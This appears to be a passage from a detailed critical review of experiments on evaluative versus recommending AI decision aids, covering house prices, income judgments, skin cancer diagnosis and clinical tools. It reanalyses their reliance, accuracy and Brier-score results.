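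People who used the evaluative design cited the evidence more often than the other groups on ten of the twelve houses. People who saw a recommendation often used the facts about the house to check it. "Here, I believe the decision aid is mistaken," one wrote, pointing out that the AI had overlooked how old the house was. The explanation-only group tended to ignore the chart and rely on the facts about the house, which fits its high underreliance.

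Some people in the evaluative group also noticed when the AI's evidence was inconclusive. One house had both positive and negative bars for "low" and for "medium", and several participants described weighing the two ranges. One participant chose medium because its bars were more balanced, and another because the house's age counted heavily against low. Someone who saw only the chart for the AI's answer could not have known that another range had about as much support.

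These comments help explain the main results, but they don't show that the design made people reason better. The paper reports no check of the coding by a second reader and no statistical test of the differences. People who have three charts in front of them and little else to discuss will naturally mention the charts, and doing so is a good sign only if the charts provide good evidence.

For one house, the evidence was misleading. Every bar for "medium" was positive and "high" had strong negative bars, but the correct answer was high. Le and colleagues report that all the participants chose medium, and they call this problem deceptive evidence.

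Here the evaluative design seems to offer no protection, and it could even do harm. A recommending design would have shown people the positive bars for the wrong answer. The evaluative design showed them those bars too, and if they examined "high", as Miller would want a careful user to do, it also gave them reasons to reject the right answer. Looking at every hypothesis helps when the AI has the right evidence but has weighed it badly, or when the evidence is evenly balanced, but not when all the evidence points the wrong way.

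Participants also could have done little about it. The six features did not include the size of the house. A large house with average construction might well be expensive, but the charts did not show whether a house was large. To catch such a mistake, users need information that the AI lacks, and in this task they had only what they already knew about houses.

Le and colleagues could probably learn more about this from their existing data. They built the test so that the AI was confident about half of its mistakes and unsure about the other half, but they report only one overreliance figure for both. If the evaluative design works by revealing uncertainty, it should reduce overreliance mainly on the unsure mistakes. There could be little or no improvement on the confident mistakes despite the 21-point average, and these are more dangerous in practice because nothing in the display warns the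 user.

### A more accurate AI reverses the result

When an AI is right half the time, a large drop in overreliance is worth a small rise in underreliance. This tradeoff gets worse as the AI becomes more accurate.

To see where the balance tips, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, and count every case in which the user either follows a wrong prediction or departs from a right one:

inappropriate reliance = *a* × underreliance + (1 − *a*) × overreliance

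The rates from the experiment give the following figures. Le and colleagues do not make this calculation, and only the first row describes conditions they tested.

| How often the AI is right | Recommending | Explanation-only | Evaluative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.8% | 47.7% | 38.9% |
| 70% | 34.6% | 45.1% | 33.1% |
| 80% | 29.0% | 43.8% | 30.2% |
| 90% | 23.4% | 42.5% | 27.3% |

The evaluative design does better at 50% and worse at 90%. The two are level when the 20.6 points of overreliance it saves, multiplied by the share of wrong predictions, equal the 6.6 points of underreliance it adds, multiplied by the share of right ones:

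20.6 × (1 − *a*) = 6.6 × *a*, so *a* = 20.6 / 27.2 ≈ 0.76

The recommending design performs best when the AI is right more than about 76% of the time. The explanation-only design beats it only when the AI is right less than about 46% of the time, and at that accuracy it would be better not to use the AI at all.

The 76% figure is imprecise because the underreliance difference it depends on is small and people varied a great deal. Judging from the spread of results within each group, sampling error alone could put the true break-even anywhere from about 60% to about 90%. The break-even also depends on how harmful each error is relative to the other, and it rises to 86% if following a wrong prediction does twice as much damage as rejecting a right one.

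A more serious problem is the assumption that people would behave the same way with a better AI. Someone who copied an AI that is right 90% of the time would rely on it inappropriately in only 10% of cases, far fewer than in either group in the table. People who learned how accurate it was would presumably defer to it more, so underreliance would fall and overreliance would rise, possibly by different amounts under the two designs. Yao (2026), in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, reviews earlier experiments and likewise warns against treating reliance as a fixed habit, since it changes with the task and with what people know of the AI's past performance.

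People may also change how carefully they check. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A more accurate AI is usually confident more often. This could make a recommendation more dangerous in the rare cases when it is wrong, but one-sided bars in an evaluative display may well have the same effect.

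The mix of cases would also change. Half of the AI's correct predictions in the experiment were ones it was unsure about, and the charts for those houses presumably gave the evaluative group conflicting signals. An AI that is right 90% of the time on ordinary houses would probably produce more clear-cut charts, making its correct answers easier to find without a recommendation. That would favour the evaluative design and raise the break-even point, but there is no way to tell how far without separate results for confident and unsure predictions.

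The calculation shows that a result obtained with an AI that is wrong half the time can't be assumed to hold for one that is usually right, but no one should use 76% as a threshold for choosing a design. Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* left decisions made in very large numbers to recommendations. Recommendations may also be better when the AI is very accurate, even for rare and important decisions.

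### Whether people got more houses right

Someone who rejects a wrong prediction may still answer incorrectly. If the AI predicts "medium" for an expensive house, a person who answers "low" has avoided overreliance but is still wrong. The break-even above therefore applies to reliance and may not hold for accuracy.

Le and colleagues define overreliance as giving the same answer as the AI when the AI is wrong, but the formula they print with this definition counts all cases in which the AI and the participant are both wrong. The two measures would be identical with two possible answers but not with three, because the participant and the AI can then choose different wrong answers. The paper doesn't make clear which measure produced the results.

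If they used the definition in words, the figures can't show which group got more houses right. Accuracy would be between 41% and 54% for the recommending group and between 38% and 61% for the evaluative group, depending on how often people who rejected a wrong prediction then picked the correct range. If they used the formula, accuracy was 54% for the recommending group, 52% for the explanation-only group and 61% for the evaluative group. The evaluative group would then have got nearly one more house in twelve right than the recommending group, and the 76% break-even would apply to accuracy as well.

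The choice also affects what 53% overreliance means. Someone choosing at random among three ranges would match the AI's wrong answer 33% of the time, but would be wrong 67% of the time. So on the first reading, the evaluative group matched the AI's wrong answers more often than chance would predict, while on the second it did better than chance on the houses the AI got wrong.

Le and colleagues base their claim that the evaluative design improved decisions on the Brier score, which compares the likelihood people gave their answer with whether that answer was right. They don't report simple accuracy. The evaluative group scored 0.267 and the recommending group 0.290, where lower is better. The difference was significant (p = 0.016), but the paper mentions no correction for comparing three pairs of groups. The simplest and strictest correction, multiplying the p-value by three, gives 0.048,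 just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference between the evaluative and explanation-only groups was more clearly significant (p = 0.003).

Lower confidence alone could account for an improvement of this size. Someone who is right on 55% of the houses would improve their score from 0.292 to 0.267 by claiming 69% confidence every time instead of 76%. The written comments make this explanation plausible, because people who compared the three charts often found the evidence mixed, which is a good reason to be less sure. Being less sure of a wrong answer is useful, particularly if it leads a person to seek a second opinion, but it is not the same as pricing the house correctly.

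All three groups scored worse on average than 0.25, the score for always claiming 50% confidence. Someone who knew nothing about houses, and so gave each range a third of the points, would have scored 0.22. The test was unusually hard, since half the predictions were wrong and some of the evidence was misleading. The evaluative design made people less overconfident, but not well calibrated.

### No sign of extra effort, and no unaided group

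The experiment does not support the other half of the common summary, that evidence takes more effort. Le and colleagues had predicted that the evaluative design would be faster, but the average times were within a minute of each other, and none of the differences came close to significance.

However, the time measurements were too imprecise to show whether the evaluative design took longer. The researchers recorded completion time in minutes, and individual times ranged from under 4 minutes to over 90, so some people had probably left the task open while they did something else. With that much variation, the evaluative design could have taken around two and a half minutes longer on average, about 15% of the total, without the experiment detecting it. The paper also doesn't report how many of the three charts people opened. Reading all three for twelve houses should take longer than reading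 one. If the evaluative design really took no longer, some participants may have looked at only one or two charts and missed the comparison that the design is meant to encourage.

Participants also rated the aid afterwards on a scale from 0 to 10. *Domain 1*, the experiment's online supplement, lists the twelve questions, which asked about the difficulty of the task, the complexity of the aid, participants' sense of control, whether they would like to use the aid often, and how far they trusted it. The evaluative group's ratings did not differ significantly from the recommending group's on any of these measures, even though the evaluative group was not shown the aid's answer. The explanation-only group, which was not shown the answer either, gave significantly worse ratings than both on every measure.

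A single question about difficulty is a cruder measure of workload than the NASA-TLX, and each person had used only one version. Le and colleagues suggest that this is why the recommending and evaluative ratings were so similar. But the explanation-only group's answers to the same questions did show frustration, so any extra burden from the evaluative design was probably smaller than theirs.

The most damaging omission is a control group without AI, though the written comments suggest that the explanation-only group could be a rough substitute. If people in that group mostly ignored the chart, their answers may be close to what unaided people would have given. In that case, the evidence helped the evaluative group reach more of the AI's correct answers without leading them to repeat more of its mistakes, which would be an excellent result. But some people in the explanation-only group may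 have misread the unlabelled chart, in which case unaided people would have done better.

The missing comparison would not have been difficult to add. In Yao's experiment on judging news items, one group had no AI, and all participants answered before seeing any advice. Participants' final answers agreed with about 61% of the AI's wrong answers, whether they saw only its prediction or also saw highlighted words. Unlike Le and colleagues, Yao could tell how many of these participants had already been wrong before they saw the advice.

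Le and colleagues list other limits: they used one dataset with only three possible answers, and their participants were laypeople. The participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and few are likely to have known what counts as an expensive house in Ames. They had the same six facts about each house as the AI and were less able than the AI to judge a price from them. Experts may behave differently, and the argument for leaving the choice to the user is strongest when the user knows something the AI doesn't. The group later tested the design on skin cancer, where a doctor can learn more by asking how long a mole has been there or feeling whether it is raised.

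## Late 2024: the income experiment finds no gain in accuracy

Kornowicz's income experiment included the no-AI group that the house-price experiment lacked. In October 2024, 375 people in Germany judged whether strangers earned more than the median. None of the four AI displays led to significantly better judgments than working alone. People who saw evidence took longer, and they took just as long when a recommendation came with it.

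### Four judgments and a bonus

Each participant judged four people, drawn at random from a pool of 20 in a long-running German household survey. The screen listed 20 characteristics of each person, including age, sex, height, education, part-time work, smoking and satisfaction with life. Participants moved a slider to show how likely they thought the person was to take home more than €1,615 a month, the median among people in work. They could look up the average for each characteristic, and they only found out how well they had done at the end.

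Participants earned £3 plus a bonus of up to £6 based on their Brier score, with no bonus for a score of 0.25 or worse. Miller had proposed the evaluative design for important decisions that come up rarely, so Kornowicz asked for only four judgments and paid more for each.

Because the bonus could not fall below zero, participants could expect to earn more by exaggerating their confidence. If the bonus rose in a straight line as the score improved, someone with a 70% chance of being right about each person could expect £1.51 by honestly claiming 70% every time, and £1.80 by claiming 80%. Kornowicz doesn't discuss this flaw. Few participants will have worked it out, and it applied to every group equally, but it makes the stated probabilities a less reliable guide to what people believed.

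The AI was a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each characteristic a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability. Kornowicz tried more complex models, but they were not significantly better. If any probability above 50% counts as a yes, the model classified 15 of the 20 people in the pool correctly. Everyone who had AI help read in the instructions that the AI was right 77% of the time.

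Kornowicz randomly assigned participants to five groups:

- **No AI** (62 people), who saw only the 20 characteristics.
- **Recommendation only** (77), who also saw the model's probability, for example 73%.
- **Evidence only** (64), who saw the arguments for and against a higher income side by side, but no probability.
- **Recommendation and evidence** (81), who saw both.
- **Evidence on request** (91), who saw two buttons, one for the arguments in favour and one for those against.

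Evidence only and evidence on request are both evaluative designs. Kornowicz treats the second, which uses buttons, as the real test of Miller's proposal because it lets users decide what to look at and when. In the preregistration, Kornowicz predicted that this group would make the best decisions, but would also take the longest and find deciding the most demanding.

### How a prediction became arguments for and against

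The evidence came from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a widely used method for explaining a single prediction. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output, and divides that difference among the person's characteristics. Each characteristic's share is the change in the output when that characteristic becomes known, averaged over every order in which the characteristics could become known. The rule comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's earnings among its members.

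The shares always add up to the gap between the score and the baseline. In an example from *Accelerating Shapley Explanation via Contributive Cooperator Selection* (2022), a model of American incomes gave one person a score of 1.73 against a baseline of −1.88, so the shares of the 13 characteristics it used added up to 3.61.

For a logistic regression, if the characteristics are treated as independent, each share is the characteristic's weight multiplied by how far the person's value is above or below the average. For example, if a university degree has a weight of 1 and 30% of people have one (both figures are invented), a graduate gets +0.7 for education and everyone else gets −0.3.

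Kornowicz put the positive shares in one bar chart as evidence for a higher income and the negative shares in another as evidence against it. Because people in a pretest had not understood bar charts well, Kornowicz also used the language model GPT-4o to turn the numbers into a paragraph of text for each side.

The text could be misleading. One sample display lists nine arguments against a higher income, including youth, smoking and the lack of a degree, and eight in favour, including being male, being tall and not working part-time. About three arguments on each side are described as strong, large or significant. Most readers would probably think the decision was close, but the model's probability of a higher income was 73%. The display also lists being divorced as an argument against a higher income and being married as an argument in favour. At least one of these must be wrong, unless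 the person had remarried. Perhaps GPT-4o misread a bar about something that was not true of the person.

### No better, but slower with evidence

These are the averages for each group. Time is per judgment, and workload is the NASA-TLX rating on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Brier score (lower is better) | Time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41.3 s | 0.264 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41.2 s | 0.275 |
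| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56.4 s | 0.292 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 s | 0.270 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 51.7 s | 0.280 |

The model alone had a Brier score of 0.178 on the pool of 20 people. Only the recommendation-only group did better on average, and the group that Kornowicz expected to do best came last. However, the differences between the five groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154).

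All three groups with evidence took significantly longer than both the group with no AI and the group with only a recommendation. Evidence on request added about 10 seconds, or a quarter, to the time for each judgment. Kornowicz had predicted that this would be the slowest design, but it was not, so the prediction formally failed.

Seeing evidence, rather than lacking a recommendation, seems to have slowed people down. Those who saw evidence took about 57 seconds with a recommendation and 56 without one, while those who saw only a recommendation were as quick as people with no AI. A design that explains its recommendations may therefore take as long to use as an evaluative one. Many comparisons of the two designs can't show this because they have no group that sees only a recommendation.

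Workload was low in every group and did not differ significantly between groups. Kornowicz suggests that the extra time, about a minute over the whole task, was too short to feel like a burden. So the claim that evidence takes more effort holds here for time, but not for how hard people found the work.

### How people used the evidence

Of the 91 people who had buttons, 57 (62.6%) opened both sides of the evidence in all four rounds. The rest varied widely in how often they clicked. People usually opened the two sides within a few seconds of each other, and they took longer to open them in the first round than in later ones.

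Kornowicz concludes that many participants engaged only superficially with the evidence. This is clearer from the time they spent than from their clicks, since most people pressed every button even though they didn't have to. In English translation, the two texts in the sample display come to about 220 words, which would take most people nearly a minute to read. The groups with evidence spent only 10 to 16 seconds longer on each judgment than the group with no AI. They may have looked at the charts or skimmed for the strongest arguments, but they can hardly have read everything and also studied the 20 characteristics as carefully as the group with no AI.

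After the last judgment, participants described how they had made their decisions. Kornowicz classified the answers with help from GPT-4o.

| | Mentioned at least one characteristic | Average number mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 92% | 3.1 |
| Recommendation only | 66% | 2.0 |
| Evidence only | 59% | 1.7 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 51% | 1.9 |
| Evidence on request | 55% | 1.6 |

All four AI groups mentioned significantly fewer characteristics than the group with no AI, and people with evidence on request mentioned the fewest. Kornowicz takes this as a sign of cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do some of one's thinking, and possibly of overreliance. If that is right, it counts against the evaluative design, which is supposed to keep people thinking about the case.

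A less worrying possibility is that people who mentioned the AI considered as many characteristics as the control group did but didn't name them. Between 38% and 53% of each AI group mentioned the AI, and an answer such as "I read the arguments for and against" includes no characteristics, even though the arguments were about the person's age, job and education.

The answers suggest that the evidence told people little they didn't already know. Across all groups, people most often mentioned having a degree, age and part-time work, which are among the model's five most important characteristics. The main exceptions are sex and life satisfaction. People mentioned life satisfaction more often than sex, although sex ranked third in the model and life satisfaction eleventh. The AI might have helped more by pointing out these two differences than by listing up to 20 arguments.

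### What the null result leaves open

Kornowicz chose the sample size to have a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect at a strict significance threshold of 0.005.

The effect in the house-price experiment was smaller than that. Le and colleagues found a gap of 0.023 in Brier score between the evaluative and recommending groups, about a third of a standard deviation, whereas a medium-sized gap is conventionally half. If a gap of a third of a standard deviation really existed between recommendation only and evidence on request, a direct comparison of these two groups would detect it only about a quarter of the time at the 0.005 threshold, and about 60% of the time at the usual 0.05. Neither paper makes this rough calculation, but it shows that the lack of significance doesn't by itself rule out an effect as small as the earlier one.

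The p-value of 0.154 also makes the groups look more alike than they were. Kornowicz used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, but does not say how many tests there were. The uncorrected value was about 0.05 if there were three, one for each hypothesis, or about 0.015 if there were ten, one for each pair of groups. The 0.005 threshold suggests ten. So there is some sign of a real difference among the five groups, and the obvious candidate is the poor score for evidence on request.

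That group scored 0.057 worse than the recommendation-only group. The published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.09 for the gap, which excludes even a small benefit from the evaluative design.

That number is weak evidence, though. It compares the best and worst of five groups, which tends to exaggerate a gap. Scores also varied most in the on-request group, so a few people who were confident and wrong may have raised its average. And it is hard to see how the buttons could have done so much harm. People who ignored them had the same information as the control group, which scored 0.200, and people who pressed them all had the same information as the evidence-only group, which scored 0.185. The on-request group's score of 0.230 is therefore probably due in part to chance.

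The recommending group in the house-price experiment saw the AI's answer together with evidence, so a fairer comparison with that experiment uses the group here that saw both. People who saw the same evidence without a recommendation scored 0.016 better than that group. The 95% interval runs from about 0.05 better to 0.02 worse, so this could easily be chance, but the difference is in the same direction as the house-price result and not much smaller.

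The conclusion therefore depends largely on which two groups one compares. The data are compatible with a modest benefit from hiding the recommendation from people who will see the evidence anyway, but they suggest that replacing a bare recommendation with evidence people must ask for is a bad idea. No AI display was clearly better than no AI. Even the recommendation-only group's lead of 0.027 over the control group could be due to chance, so the experiment gives little support to recommendations either.

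### Why incomes may differ from houses

The most important difference is probably the number of hypotheses. In the house-price experiment, which had three price ranges, evidence about one range left open which of the other two was more likely. The income experiment had only two possible answers, so every argument for a higher income was also an argument against a lower one, and a single set of bars covered both. Evidence about the other price ranges seemed to make people more selective about when to agree with the AI, but an experiment with two hypotheses has no such extra evidence to show. Kornowicz recommends that future studies use more than two hypotheses.

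The income task also had more features than the house task, 20 rather than six. Le and colleagues told participants which three features of a house mattered most. Kornowicz's sample text even includes eating meat, which it describes as having a minimal influence. Going through such a list takes effort and rarely changes the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people check an AI less when checking is more work.

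The format of the evidence may have made this worse. People saw bars for and against in both experiments, but the bars showed weights of evidence in the house experiment and SHAP values in the income experiment. SHAP bars add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, not to a probability. Kornowicz notes that even data scientists have struggled with similar charts, and added text for this reason. But the text replaced exact lengths with words such as "strong" and "medium", which made it harder to see which side had more support overall. No group saw charts without text, so the experiment can't show whether the text helped.

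Kornowicz also notes that participants in the house-price experiment saw some evidence by default, apparently the chart for the low price range, and might have fixated on it. Requiring people to ask for evidence avoids that, but some never ask. This difference can't explain the whole result, because the evidence-only group saw all the evidence immediately and did not score significantly better than the others.

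A stronger explanation is that the model was only slightly more accurate than people working alone. The control group scored 0.200 and the model 0.178, so someone who copied the model's probability every time would have gained only 0.022 on average, and 44% of the people working alone did better than the model. No way of presenting an AI's output can help much if the AI is barely more accurate than its users. Kornowicz accepts this as a possible explanation but doubts that it fully explains the result, citing a study in which an AI was up to 15.5 percentage points better than unaided people and still didn't improve their results.

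The income model was right on about three quarters of the cases in the pool, which is also close to the 76% break-even point calculated from the house-price figures. If participants had relied on it at the rates seen in the house-price experiment, inappropriate reliance would have been 31.8% with a recommending design and 31.6% with an evaluative one. Those rates may not apply to the income experiment, partly because its participants, unlike those in the house-price experiment, knew how accurate their AI was. Still, by this calculation, which is not Kornowicz's, the two experiments need not conflict.

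Finally, each person made only four judgments, compared with twelve in the house-price experiment. A score based on four is noisier, since one unlucky draw from the pool of 20 can ruin it. Individual scores varied about one and a half to two times as much as in the house-price experiment, so the margin of error for a comparison between two groups was about twice as large, even though more people took part. Four rounds also leave little time to learn how to use an unfamiliar display. Even if the design is meant for rare decisions, as Miller might argue, a doctor who uses such a tool once a week will have had far more practice after a year.

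### No measure of overreliance

Kornowicz does not report overreliance or underreliance. The suggestion that participants may have relied on the AI too much comes from how they described their decisions, not from how often they followed its mistakes. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the main house-price finding that people follow a wrong AI less often when its answer is hidden. It shows only that hiding the answer did not measurably improve participants' probability estimates in this task.

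Kornowicz (2025) explains in *Human Integration in AI*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the study, that the omission was deliberate. The study focused on the quality of decisions, so participants answered only once, with the AI's help already on the screen. Two other experiments in the dissertation do measure reliance, by asking for an answer before and after the advice.

Even so, the data Kornowicz has put online include most of what is needed to calculate the missing rates. Anyone who also knows the model's prediction for each of the 20 people could count how often participants ended up on the same side of 50% as the model. The control group would provide the unaided baseline that the house-price experiment lacks.

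Each participant saw one AI mistake on average, and about 28% would have seen none if the draw was purely random. That gives roughly 60 to 90 mistakes per group, which is probably enough to detect a fall in overreliance as large as the 21-point fall in the house-price experiment, but not one half that size.

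## 2024 and 2025: clinicians try evidence for competing diagnoses

The participants in the house-price and income experiments had little knowledge that the AI lacked, so they had few grounds for overruling its evidence. Clinicians have more grounds to do so, because a dermatologist who sees that the AI has mistaken a hair for part of a lesion, for instance, can ignore that piece of evidence and keep the rest. Several studies have now given clinicians evidence for competing diagnoses, but the results reveal more about what clinicians want from such a tool than about whether it improves their diagnoses.

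### Sixteen skin lesions and two interfaces

In August 2025, Le and colleagues revised their house-price paper to add a second application, skin cancer diagnosis. Participants first described their role and their experience of diagnosing skin cancer, from none to expert. They then judged eight images of skin lesions with the recommending version of the tool and eight others with the evaluative version, dividing 100 points among seven diagnoses for each image. Afterwards they compared the two versions on preference scales and gave an interview.

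Reliance is easier to measure with seven possible answers. Someone choosing at random would match the AI's hidden prediction 14% of the time, compared with 33% for the three price ranges, so less of the measured "overreliance" should be due to chance.

The evaluative version also takes more work to use thoroughly. The study used seven image features as evidence, so a participant who examined every diagnosis would have up to 49 bars to compare for each image, against at most seven in the recommending version. *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid* tells participants that they don't need to view all the hypotheses, and few clinicians would want to. A dermatologist who can already see that a lesion isn't vascular has no reason to open the chart for vascular lesions. However, clinicians who skip some diagnoses could miss the right one.

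Some interview questions covered things the house-price experiment could not. Interviewers asked participants whether they had used evidence they found themselves in the original image. If experts often did so, and were right to, that would support leaving the choice to them. Interviewers also asked whether participants had looked at the highlighted areas of skin or at the weights, which would help show whether they were checking the AI's evidence or just adding up its bars.

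For a third question, participants compared the accuracy and reliability of the two versions of the tool. The versions differ only in who picks the diagnosis to examine, so a participant who finds one more accurate may be reacting to the display, or to having seen easier images with that version.

The abstract of the revised paper describes "promising results in improving human decisions". That phrase covers house prices as well as skin cancer, and the house-price result was a modest improvement in Brier score, so the phrase is not evidence that the evaluative design improved diagnoses.

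With eight images per version, a study like this needs many clinicians to measure overreliance. Suppose ten take part and the AI is wrong about two of the eight images in each set, which gives 20 wrong predictions per version that a clinician could follow. If clinicians follow about half of them, the margin of error on the difference between versions is roughly 31 percentage points either way, even if every judgement counts as independent. That is larger than the 21-point fall in the house-price experiment. Making the AI wrong on half the images would narrow the margin to about 22 points, but the clinicians would then be testing an AI too inaccurate for hospitals to buy. These figures are illustrative and don't come from Le and colleagues.

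The order in which participants use the two versions is harder to control for in a small study. Balancing both the order and the set of images used with each version takes four combinations, so with ten participants, each combination has only two or three people. The two orders also differ in what participants have seen by the time they switch. Those who start with the recommending version have seen eight of the AI's answers and may have formed a view of how good it is, while those who start with the evaluative version have seen only evidence.

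The task also tested only part of a clinician's expertise. Participants could use their experience to read a magnified photograph, but they couldn't touch the lesion or question the patient, for example about whether the mole had grown recently. Their mistakes had no consequences for patients.

### How the tool finds its evidence

The AI was given the facts about a house, such as its age. With a photograph, it has to find the evidence before weighing it, so more can go wrong. In *Visual Evaluative AI*, Le and colleagues describe two ways to find this evidence.

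One way shows the clinician named features, such as "whitish veil". The researchers took 50 images with a whitish veil and 50 without, and looked for a direction in the neural network's internal numbers that separates the two groups. The further a new image lies in that direction, the more strongly the tool registers a veil. They did this for twelve features. The main image collection has no labels for such features, so the researchers learned the directions from a different collection and applied them to the main one.

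In the other method, software condenses the network's 2,048 internal features into a handful of unnamed patterns that recur across images, and someone then has to work out what each pattern is by looking at highlighted patches of skin. This can reveal features that the network uses but nobody thought to label. The seven features in the clinician study seem to have come from this method, since they include reddish structures and hair, neither of which is among the twelve named features.

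In both cases, the tool then replaces the network's final step with weights of evidence. This lowers performance only slightly. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for three standard image-recognition networks. The F1 score combines how often the model is right when it gives a diagnosis with how many of the true cases it finds.

| | Original network | Eight unnamed patterns | Twelve named features |
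|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 73.1 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 74.1 |

Scores typically varied by 5 to 8 points between training runs, so most of these gaps are small by comparison. With ResNeXt-50, seven patterns were enough to match the original network, and using up to 40 did not improve the results further. Using fewer patterns makes for a simpler display, because the clinician has fewer bars to read. Kornowicz's participants had up to 20 arguments to read for a single yes-or-no question.

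A high F1 score shows that the features predict the diagnosis in this collection of images, but not that a doctor would accept them as reasons. Le and colleagues take the scores as a sign that the evidence is accurate too, which doesn't follow, because a model can reach the right diagnosis from a feature that has nothing to do with the disease, and hair was one of the seven features in the study.

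Overlapping features are another problem. Two of the seven were called "irregular pigmentation", and a third was "dark irregular pigmentation". Like the house-price model, the tool treats its features as independent. If one dark, uneven patch triggers all three, and each has a weight of +0.7 for melanoma (an invented figure), the total of +2.1 multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 8, whereas counting the patch once would only double them. A clinician who sees three blue bars in a row could easily mistake one observation for three.

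Overdiagnosis of rare diseases is a risk here, although the house-price task ruled it out. The researchers balanced the training data so that each of the seven diagnoses had 1,000 images. In the original collection, only 75 of 10,015 images showed a dermatofibroma, a harmless lump in the skin. Evidence that multiplies the odds of that diagnosis by 10 would raise its probability to about 62% if all seven were equally common, but only to about 7% if it were as rare as in the original collection. Experienced dermatologists would probably allow for its rarity without thinking, but a trainee might not.

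### What an expert could do with the evidence

The hair feature also shows how the evaluative design might help an expert. Suppose the evidence for melanoma adds up to +1.0, including +0.8 from hair, and the evidence for an ordinary mole adds up to +0.6, including −0.3 from hair. The AI's answer is melanoma. A dermatologist who knows that hair is irrelevant can remove it, which leaves +0.2 for melanoma and +0.9 for a mole.

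With the recommending version, the same dermatologist would see that the case for melanoma had mostly collapsed, but not that the case for a mole had become stronger. The evaluative version shows both. (The figures are again invented.)

This only works if the clinician looks at more than one diagnosis. Tim Miller, who proposed the evaluative design, also helped design two AI diagnosis tools after a series of workshops with clinicians. In a conference abstract, Miller reports that the clinicians valued the support for collaborative thinking and the attention to how they already make decisions. They also liked being able to see why the tool rated a feature as important. But they warned of secondary risks, including "gaming the system".

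A doctor could game an evaluative tool by looking up only the diagnosis they already favour and citing whatever supports it. Nearly every diagnosis will have some evidence in its favour, so a doctor who wants to justify or avoid a biopsy can probably find support for that choice. A recommending tool is harder to use this way because it names one answer, and a doctor who departs from it has to explain why.

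The same freedom can mislead someone acting in good faith. The trainee anaesthetists who did best in Jenny Rudolph's study tried to prove their first idea wrong. An evaluative tool makes that easy by showing evidence against the chosen diagnosis, but it makes seeking confirmation just as easy. Researchers could find out whether clinicians test their diagnosis or seek confirmation from a log of which charts they open, and in what order.

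Miller's abstract mentions a larger controlled study with clinicians from the International Dermatology Society. Such a study could recruit enough specialists to measure reliance properly, which is difficult when each hospital has only a few.

### Similar patients instead of features

Doctors often reason from earlier patients rather than from lists of features. Federico Cabitza and colleagues built on this in *Never Tell Me the Odds* (2024), a study of 16 orthopaedists looking for fractures in spinal X-rays. They first gave their own answer, then saw similar past cases for both possible answers, fracture and no fracture, and answered again.

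The similar cases did not notably improve accuracy, but they made the orthopaedists more confident. Cabitza and colleagues see that as encouraging. It could equally be a problem, because people who become more confident without becoming more accurate may end up overconfident. People may also become more confident just by looking at the X-ray a second time.

The study recorded each orthopaedist's first answer before any help, which the house-price and income experiments did not do. But none of the orthopaedists received a recommendation, so the study can't show whether similar cases are better or worse than a recommendation, or whether hiding the AI's answer reduced overreliance.

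In *From Oracular to Judicial* (2025), Cabitza and colleagues did compare their next design with a conventional aid. The conventional "oracular" aid gives its answer directly, while the "judicial" one shows contrasting explanations for different diagnoses and leaves the decision to the doctor. Less experienced users benefited less from the judicial aid. In the spinal X-ray study, however, less experienced doctors in particular felt that the similar cases helped them, so doctors' feeling that evidence helps them may be a poor guide to whether it does.

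Evidence might favour experts because a doctor choosing between two sets of similar X-rays has to notice which resemblances matter, which is much of what experience teaches, whereas anyone can use a recommendation. Earlier skin-cancer research by Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020, fits this explanation. They found that physicians with good AI support were more accurate than either physicians or the AI alone, and that the least experienced gained the most.

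They also compared ways of presenting the AI's output. Showing a probability for each diagnosis worked better than showing similar images. A list of probabilities isn't quite a recommendation, but it shows which diagnosis the AI rated most likely, which is why Miller was wary of such lists.

That doesn't settle the matter for evaluative designs, because similar images are only one kind of evidence and the benefits of "good quality" support are little guide to what happens when the AI is wrong. But it suggests a drawback that the averages from lay experiments would hide. Hiding the answer may mainly protect experts, who are better at catching the AI's mistakes anyway, and mainly deprive novices, who most need its correct answers. If so, a hospital would do better to choose a design for each group.

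### Nine infants in a Norwegian clinic

The studies above all used stored images. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025) studied an AI tool in a hospital. Over 18 months, they observed a Norwegian team developing software that uses three-minute videos of infants to predict cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by damage to the developing brain. Three clinicians tried the software with nine infants in a screening programme.

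Few clinicians specialize in this screening, and their knowledge is hard to put into words. One described the assessment as holistic, a "gut feeling" that comes from observing the child. This resembles Miller's account of experts, whose hypotheses come from intuition. It is also a problem for tools built on named features, because a clinician who can't say which movements arouse suspicion will struggle to check a chart that weights each movement.

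The team had already tried the usual methods of explaining the model, but these didn't satisfy the clinicians. So they built an application and revised it in response to the clinicians' feedback. The clinicians met the team after each infant, and the team decided what to work on before the next infant arrived. A simple graph of the AI's prediction proved effective. The clinicians were willing to trust the tool once they could examine a prediction in detail and compare it with their own assessment, and they did not need to know how the model worked inside.

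Sporsem and colleagues interpret this through Miller's framework and propose the term "evaluative requirements" for features that let users scrutinise an AI's output and compare it with their own judgement. Miller used "evaluative" differently, to describe AI that helps people evaluate their own hypotheses without telling them its answer. In the Norwegian clinic, the clinicians evaluated the AI's answer, which it gave as a risk from 0 to 100%. By the definitions used for the other experiments, this is a recommending design in which the user decides first.

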